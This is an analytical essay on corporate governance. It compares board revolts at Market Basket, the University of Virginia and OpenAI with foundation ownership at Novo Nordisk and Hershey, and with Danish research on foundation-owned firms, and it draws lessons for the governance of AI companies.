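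Staff had help in both successful revolts. At the University of Virginia, it came from donors and from Governor McDonnell, who could ask the whole board to resign and whose support for the board lasted less than two weeks. At Market Basket, it came from customers, suppliers and a buyer for the majority owners' shares. Market Basket's 2025 board, by contrast, kept the backing of the people who could replace it. A mission board that answers to a trust or foundation needs the same backing before it dismisses a chief executive, and needs to know that the backing will last.

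The choice of an interim leader matters in any organisation. At the University of Virginia, Zeithaml stepped back within days, and at OpenAI, Mira Murati joined the campaign for Sam Altman's return, but Mulligan stayed in the job at Market Basket. Other boards could also easily copy the written list. It gave Market Basket's directors nine months of evidence that Demoulas would not cooperate, and gave him a chance to prove them wrong.

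Suspending the chief executive's allies would be much riskier at an AI company than at Market Basket, which could run 90 stores without six members of its management. Marram, the invented company, has 20 researchers who can train its largest model, so suspending five would remove a quarter of them. A rival might offer those five jobs the same day, and their colleagues would have a new reason to follow.

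A walkout also works differently from a threat to join a competitor. Striking drivers lose wages every week and want their old jobs back, so the strike needs enough of them to hold out together. A researcher with a good offer can leave alone without losing pay. In the model of OpenAI's staff, she becomes more likely to leave as she expects more colleagues to leave, even if nobody organises them. Removing organisers is therefore less effective at preventing such departures than at stopping a strike.

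Equity can keep employees at a company or, as at OpenAI, give them a reason to demand the chief executive's return. Market Basket's employees had wages and profit-sharing to protect, but they owned no shares that could lose half their value in a weekend.

The greatest difference between Market Basket and OpenAI is how much time their boards had. Market Basket's board had 15 weeks between the suspension and the dismissal to investigate and attempt mediation, while the stores stayed open. OpenAI's directors lost the support of almost all the company's staff in three days. An AI company's board would therefore need to investigate more before it suspends anyone.

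## Foundations that own companies: Novo Nordisk, Hershey and the Danish evidence

The directors who removed Market Basket's chief executive for good in 2025 had the backing of its majority owners. An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that holds a controlling share of a company's votes, often with a much smaller share of its capital, so its mission board has that kind of backing permanently. Such foundations control Novo Nordisk, Maersk and Carlsberg in Denmark, Bosch in Germany and Rolex in Switzerland.

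### How an industrial foundation works

A founder typically sets up an industrial foundation by giving it shares in a mature company, sometimes because no heir can or wants to take over. The gift is irrevocable. Nobody can demand dividends from the foundation, and it cannot dissolve itself while its purpose remains valid, unless it goes bankrupt. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) report in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* that the foundation's charter usually makes keeping the company its most important aim. Many foundations also donate money, especially to research.

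Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, found it striking that many successful companies have spent decades under boards that appoint their own members. Economists might expect foundation-owned companies to do badly, because no one with a personal claim on the profits is watching the managers.

Foundation ownership of companies is common in Denmark, where a public authority supervises the foundations, but rare in the United States. American tax law heavily penalises private foundations that hold a controlling interest of 20 per cent or more in a business. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so it can hold 26 per cent of OpenAI.

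Novo Nordisk makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. It has two classes of shares, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all the A shares through an investment company, Novo Holdings. Each A share carries ten votes and each B share one. If the A shares make up a fraction *a* of the capital, their share of the votes is:

10*a* ÷ (1 + 9*a*)

Novo Nordisk's A shares make up 24 per cent of its share capital and carry 76 per cent of the votes, according to the company's figures. The Novo Foundation owns the A shares and some B shares, which together give it about 28 per cent of the capital and 77 per cent of the votes.

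The A shares keep a majority of the votes until they fall below one eleventh of the capital. Novo Nordisk could therefore issue enough new B shares to bring its share capital to about 2.6 times its present size before the A shares lost that majority. The Novo Foundation's articles also forbid it to sell the A shares, so its board cannot accept a takeover bid for them. Anthropic and OpenAI also separate votes from capital, but their special shares give a mission body the right to choose directors rather than extra votes on every matter.

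### How the Novo Foundation replaced the board

Novo Nordisk launched Wegovy in 2021 and became Europe's most valuable company. It then ran short of supply, made commercial mistakes and lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. In May 2025 the company ousted its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, over concern that it was losing its lead, according to *Novo Nordisk Chair Helge Lund and six other board members* (Jacobsen, 2025).

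That summer, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chairs the Novo Foundation and ran Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016, pressed the directors to name a new chief executive faster. They chose Mike Doustdar, who announced large layoffs in September. Sørensen supported Doustdar but still thought the board had reacted too slowly to the company's decline in the United States.

Novo Nordisk's board, chaired by Helge Lund, proposed adding a few directors with new skills while keeping some continuity. The Novo Foundation wanted to replace more of the directors. On 21 October, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two sides could not agree and that, in light of the foundation's majority of the votes, the board would call an extraordinary shareholders' meeting. Lund, his vice-chair and the five other independent directors would all step down.

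The only directors who planned to stay were Kasim Kutay, who runs Novo Holdings, and four elected by employees. On 14 November the shareholders made Sørensen chair and elected three more of the Novo Foundation's candidates. Another candidate, Mikael Dolsten, the former head of research at the drug company Pfizer, had withdrawn the day before for personal reasons.

Gronholt-Pedersen (2025) reported that Lund told the meeting he and the Novo Foundation had also disagreed about "governance principles". The foundation's own rules call for an independent chair at Novo Nordisk. They also allow a person to sit on two boards only if those boards are next to each other in the chain of ownership, which runs from the foundation through Novo Holdings to the company. Sørensen's two jobs broke both rules.

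The Novo Foundation therefore granted itself exceptions to its governance principles. Its *Novo Group Governance Principles Temporary Exceptions* explains that the need for a leader with deep experience of the group "currently outweighs the need to ensure arm's length relationship". Sørensen is to serve for two or three years and find a permanent chair. BioSpace reported that he told investors the foundation did not want to govern this way in the long term. Investors could see from the published document which rules the foundation was suspending and why, but nobody outside the foundation could refuse the exceptions.

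### Investors' objections and the results since

Several large investors refused to support the changes. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, held a 1.79 per cent stake worth $5.54 billion. It said before the meeting that it would abstain and gave no reason, according to Reuters (2025). Bloomberg's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025) reported that the pension fund for California's teachers planned to vote against the changes. ISS, which advises shareholders on how to vote, recommended abstaining because of "limited transparency and accountability to minority shareholders", according to Asianet Newsable.

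The Novo Foundation's 77 per cent of the votes would have elected Sørensen even if every other shareholder had voted against him. The Norwegian fund abstained again when he stood for re-election in March 2026, this time citing concerns about shareholder protection (Chopping, 2026, *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*).

The new board did bring in people from outside the group. In February 2026 it nominated Jan van de Winkel, who runs the Danish biotechnology company Genmab, and Ramona Sequeira, a former executive of the Japanese drug maker Takeda, according to Finance News Network's *Novo Nordisk Boosts Board with Industry Veterans*.

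Novo Nordisk's business has improved somewhat, with mixed results. In the third quarter of 2026, sales rose 4 per cent at constant exchange rates and sales of obesity drugs rose 22 per cent, according to RTTNews' *Novo Nordisk Q3 Adj. Operating Profit Increases, Obesity Sales Up 22%* (2026). Net profit fell 16 per cent. Adjusted operating profit rose 27 per cent, partly because 9 billion kroner of reorganisation spending had lowered the figure for the same quarter of 2025. The company also raised its forecast for the year. It now expects adjusted sales to finish between 2 per cent lower and 2 per cent higher, having previously forecast a fall of up to 6 per cent.

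It is hard to credit the new directors with this, because the old board had appointed Doustdar and he had announced his plans before its members left. A drug company's sales in any one year also depend heavily on research and factories it paid for years earlier.

### Why the decision held

OpenAI's directors also had the legal right to make their decision in 2023, and investors could not remove them, just as Novo Nordisk's investors could not outvote the Novo Foundation. Unlike OpenAI's board, the Novo Foundation needed little from anyone who disagreed with it.

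Doustdar kept his job and had Sørensen's public support, so employees had no popular leader to bring back. The company was also cutting jobs, so a threat to resign would have been much less alarming than it was at OpenAI. Investors could sell their shares, but they could not withdraw money from the business, which earned billions of kroner every quarter. The company would also keep its patents and factories regardless of who chaired the board.

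The Novo Foundation was also better prepared than OpenAI's board, which went through two interim chief executives in a weekend. The foundation named Sørensen as its candidate on the day the dispute became public, which gave shareholders 24 days to consider him before the vote. They already knew him because he had run the company for 16 years.

Jørgensen's removal in May is a closer parallel to Sam Altman's dismissal, because in both cases a chief executive lost his job. Jørgensen was not reinstated, but Novo Nordisk had removed him over poor commercial results, which gave shareholders little reason to demand his return, whereas OpenAI's employees and investors expected to make a great deal of money under Altman.

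Replacing the board was also a commercial decision. The Novo Foundation and the investors who objected to Sørensen both wanted the company to sell more medicine, but they disagreed about how much power he should have. The foundation would face a harder test if it told Novo Nordisk to withhold a profitable drug that regulators had approved, since managers, staff and investors would all stand to lose.

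### Hershey's attempted sale

Milton Hershey, the American chocolate maker, left control of his company to a charitable trust that supports a school for needy children. The trust resembles an industrial foundation, but the children come first and the company is a means of paying for their education. By 2002 more than half of the trust's money was in Hershey shares. That July the trustees announced that they would sell their controlling stake and spread the proceeds across other investments, as a cautious trustee normally would.

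Workers and residents of Hershey, where the company was the main employer, campaigned against the sale because they feared that a buyer would move jobs elsewhere. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, sued to stop it because he thought it would harm the local community. He argued in court that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts", as quoted in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey’s Trust*. He won a preliminary injunction, and the trustees gave up the sale in September.

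Hershey's trustees had formal authority over the shares, but in practice the attorney general, who supervises charities, overruled them. The attorneys general who pressed OpenAI in 2025 also kept a charity in control of a company, but they relied on that charity's purpose of benefiting humanity. At Hershey, the attorney general defended workers and residents, whom the trust was not mainly meant to help. An elected official may find it easier to protect voters than a charity's beneficiaries, especially when the beneficiaries are children.

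### What Hershey's share price measured

The failed sale created an unusual natural experiment because investors repriced the company twice within a few months, first when the trust seemed likely to give up control and again when it kept control. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) used the two price changes to estimate the cost of the trust's control.

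Their method, an event study, separates the effect of a piece of news from ordinary movements in the stock market. The researcher first estimates how a company's shares usually move with the market. The abnormal return on the day of the news is then:

actual return − (α + β × the market's return)

Here α is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and β measures how strongly the share's price follows the market. Suppose α is zero and β is 0.5. If the market rises 2 per cent on a day when the shares rise 26 per cent, the abnormal return is 25 per cent.

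Hershey's shares jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the sale. Klick and Sitkoff found an abnormal return of more than 25 per cent. When the trustees abandoned the sale, the price dropped to $65.00, an abnormal return of nearly minus 12 per cent. A fall of that size implies a price of about $74 just before, so investors had probably begun to doubt the sale while the case was in court.

Klick and Sitkoff concluded that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. They put the trust's loss at roughly $850 million and described it as an agency cost, meaning a loss people suffer because those acting for them do not serve them well. In their view, the attorney general hurt the children he was supposed to protect, denied the trust a safer portfolio and preserved an inefficient form of ownership.

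The share price is good evidence that shareholders lost money when the sale failed, but weaker evidence of how badly the trust had been running the company. Buyers often pay more than the market price even for a well-run business, because they expect to save money by combining it with their own or to face less competition. If a buyer would have paid 15 per cent extra for Hershey under ordinary owners, only about 10 of the 25 percentage points would reflect the cost of the trust's control.

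Shareholders' gains also don't measure the welfare of everyone affected. A buyer might have saved money partly by closing a factory in Hershey, which would have moved part of the $2.7 billion from workers to shareholders. When another sale seemed possible, August Memmi, a local official, told Florida Trend, "If Hershey goes away, we lose that identity." That loss would be real, though difficult to put a price on.

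Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, thought a trustee could reasonably have supported or opposed the sale, but it called the conduct of the attorney general and the courts "outrageous". That seems fair, because the trustees were in a better position than an attorney general who was running for governor to weigh the children's interests against the risk of holding so many shares in one company.

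Hershey has stayed independent. In 2016 its board rejected a $23 billion takeover bid from Mondelez, the maker of Oreo biscuits, and Mondelez gave up two months later.

### What the Danish studies found

Novo Nordisk and Hershey are famous because of their disputes, so they may be poor guides to how foundation ownership usually works. Denmark has enough industrial foundations for researchers to compare them statistically with other owners. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his co-authors have done much of this work.

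For their main study, Thomsen and colleagues used the official register of foundations to identify the companies that foundations controlled. They excluded financial firms and those with assets below 1 million kroner (about €130,000). They followed the remaining 394 companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other limited liability companies.

The average foundation-owned company had 817 employees, compared with 38 for the average company overall. The researchers therefore adjusted for size, profitability and industry, and ran separate comparisons with large companies and with family firms, defined as those in which a family owned at least 5 per cent.

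| Foundation-owned companies' | Compared with all others | Compared with other large companies | Compared with family firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity as a share of assets | 11 points higher | 8 points higher | 6 points higher |
| Departures of top managers per year | 0.07 fewer | 0.08 fewer | 0.03 fewer, on weak evidence |
| Chance of closing or being taken over | Lower | Lower | No clear difference |
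| Score for long-term investment | Slightly higher | Slightly lower | No clear difference |

The most consistent finding is that foundation-owned companies have less debt. In every comparison, they had more equity, which is the part of a company's assets that its owners have financed. A company with more equity can survive a longer run of bad years.

Managers of foundation-owned companies also tended to stay longer, but after a year of losses they were about as likely to leave as managers of other companies. The study suggests that dismissing a relative may be harder for a family than dismissing a professional manager is for a foundation. Novo Nordisk was still profitable when it ousted Jørgensen, but his removal after several profit warnings is also consistent with a foundation owner whose patience is limited.

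The investment score fits less well with the hope that foundations will make companies plan further ahead. It combines research spending, capital spending and the lifespan of a company's assets. Large foundation-owned companies scored lower on it than other large companies. The measure is crude, because unlisted companies often do not report their research spending. Even so, the study's overall finding of long-term behaviour comes much more from cautious finance than from greater investment.

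Survival looks like the most impressive result. A foundation-owned company had a 30 per cent chance of lasting beyond 40 years, compared with 10 per cent for others. *Industrial foundations live forever*, Copenhagen Business School's own summary, quotes Thomsen's claim that foundation-owned companies last five times longer than others.

### Profits and the distance between boards

The main study did not test whether foundation ownership makes companies more profitable. It cited earlier research, including Thomsen and Rose's *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), as evidence that foundation-owned companies can compete successfully with others. Thomsen and Rose examined the share returns and market value of Danish companies between 1996 and 1999. They considered this a demanding test because foundation-owned companies arguably do not try to maximise the value of their shares.

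German evidence is less favourable. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* found that foundation-owned companies had somewhat weaker financial performance and more conservative financing than similar family firms. Together, the studies suggest that a company can do about as well under a foundation as under other owners, but they do not establish that it will do better.

How a foundation governs a company may matter more than whether a foundation owns it. Hansmann and Thomsen studied 121 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008, according to Tinbergen Institute's *ACLE Law & Economics Seminars Amsterdam* (2012). They measured what they called "managerial distance", which reflects how separate a foundation's board is from the company it oversees. Companies performed better when the distance was greater, perhaps because a separate board can judge managers more objectively.

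That result is a warning for OpenAI, whose two boards overlap heavily, and for Novo Nordisk while Sørensen chairs both organisations. But Hansmann and Thomsen measured commercial performance, and a foundation that oversees safety may need directors close enough to the company to understand its products.

Industrial foundations helped pay for some of this research. A correction to the main study (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019, *Corrigendum*) disclosed grants for the project from nine of them, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, that the original article had left out. The funding is a good reason for other researchers to repeat the work, though it does not make the results wrong, and the article reports several findings that are unflattering to foundations.

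### The problem of selection

Founders decide which companies foundations own, so it is difficult to tell what effect foundation ownership has. A founder is unlikely to create a foundation to preserve a failing business. She may create one because her company already has steady profits, little debt and loyal managers, and these would then be causes of foundation ownership rather than results of it. Thomsen and colleagues accept that such selection is very likely.

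The problem is worse for the survival figures, because founders often create a foundation about 30 years after starting the company, so the foundation-owned group leaves out almost every business that failed young. The researchers dealt with this partly by looking only at companies that had reached the age of 30. Of those, 70 per cent of the foundation-owned companies were still operating at 60, compared with 20 per cent of the others. That works out to about 1.2 per cent of the foundation-owned companies disappearing each year, and about 5.2 per cent of the rest.

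This is a fairer comparison, but selection could still explain the gap. Suppose a strong company has a 75 per cent chance of surviving from age 30 to 60 and a weak one has a 10 per cent chance, whoever owns them. If 92 per cent of the foundation-owned companies were strong and only 15 per cent of the others were, about 70 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second would survive, as in Denmark. Selection would have to be that severe to account for the whole gap, so foundation ownership may well explain some of it, though the data cannot show how much.

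A better test would need companies that came under foundation ownership for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as an accident of tax law or a founder's sudden death. Without such a test, the study did not recommend requiring companies to adopt the form. It suggested that the form would suit only companies with solid equity and enough cash flow to fund much of their own growth.

### Patents and factories compared with researchers and rented chips

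Most AI companies do not meet that description. OpenAI still needs outside money, so its investors' willingness to keep investing limits what its Foundation can do. Special shares can protect a foundation's voting power when a company issues stock, but the company still has to find buyers for that stock.

AI companies also differ from Novo Nordisk and Hershey in how much they depend on staff. Novo Nordisk needs scientists, but its patents stay with the company when the inventors leave, and they keep competitors from copying its drugs for years. Hershey's brands and factories last even longer. An AI company also owns its trained models, but competitors may release better ones within months, so the company's value depends more on the people who will train the next model.

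Suppose that Marram, the invented company that trains AI models to design medicines, is worth $2 billion, and that losing its 20 key researchers would destroy 80 per cent of the value of its future models. If those models account for all of Marram's value, the company would be worth only $400 million after the researchers left. If patented medicines already on sale account for $1.5 billion, it would still be worth $1.6 billion. The Marram Foundation could defy the researchers much more easily in the second case.

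A drug company also usually controls its most important equipment. Novo Nordisk can decide for itself to shrink its factory network, as it did in 2026. An AI company that rents its chips needs a supplier's agreement to expand, and some suppliers train competing models.

The contrast between drug companies and AI companies has limits. Novo Nordisk's patents and factories did not stop Eli Lilly from taking its customers, and an AI company can become more like a drug company as it saves cash, gains long-term customers and builds its own data centres. Anthropic's cash reserves would already let its board withstand a short dispute with investors.

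The largest difference between the Danish companies and OpenAI may be timing. Danish founders typically hand over a company to a foundation after decades, once it can pay for itself and run without them. OpenAI put a nonprofit in charge before it had a product, and then had to find the researchers, the chips and nearly all of the money.
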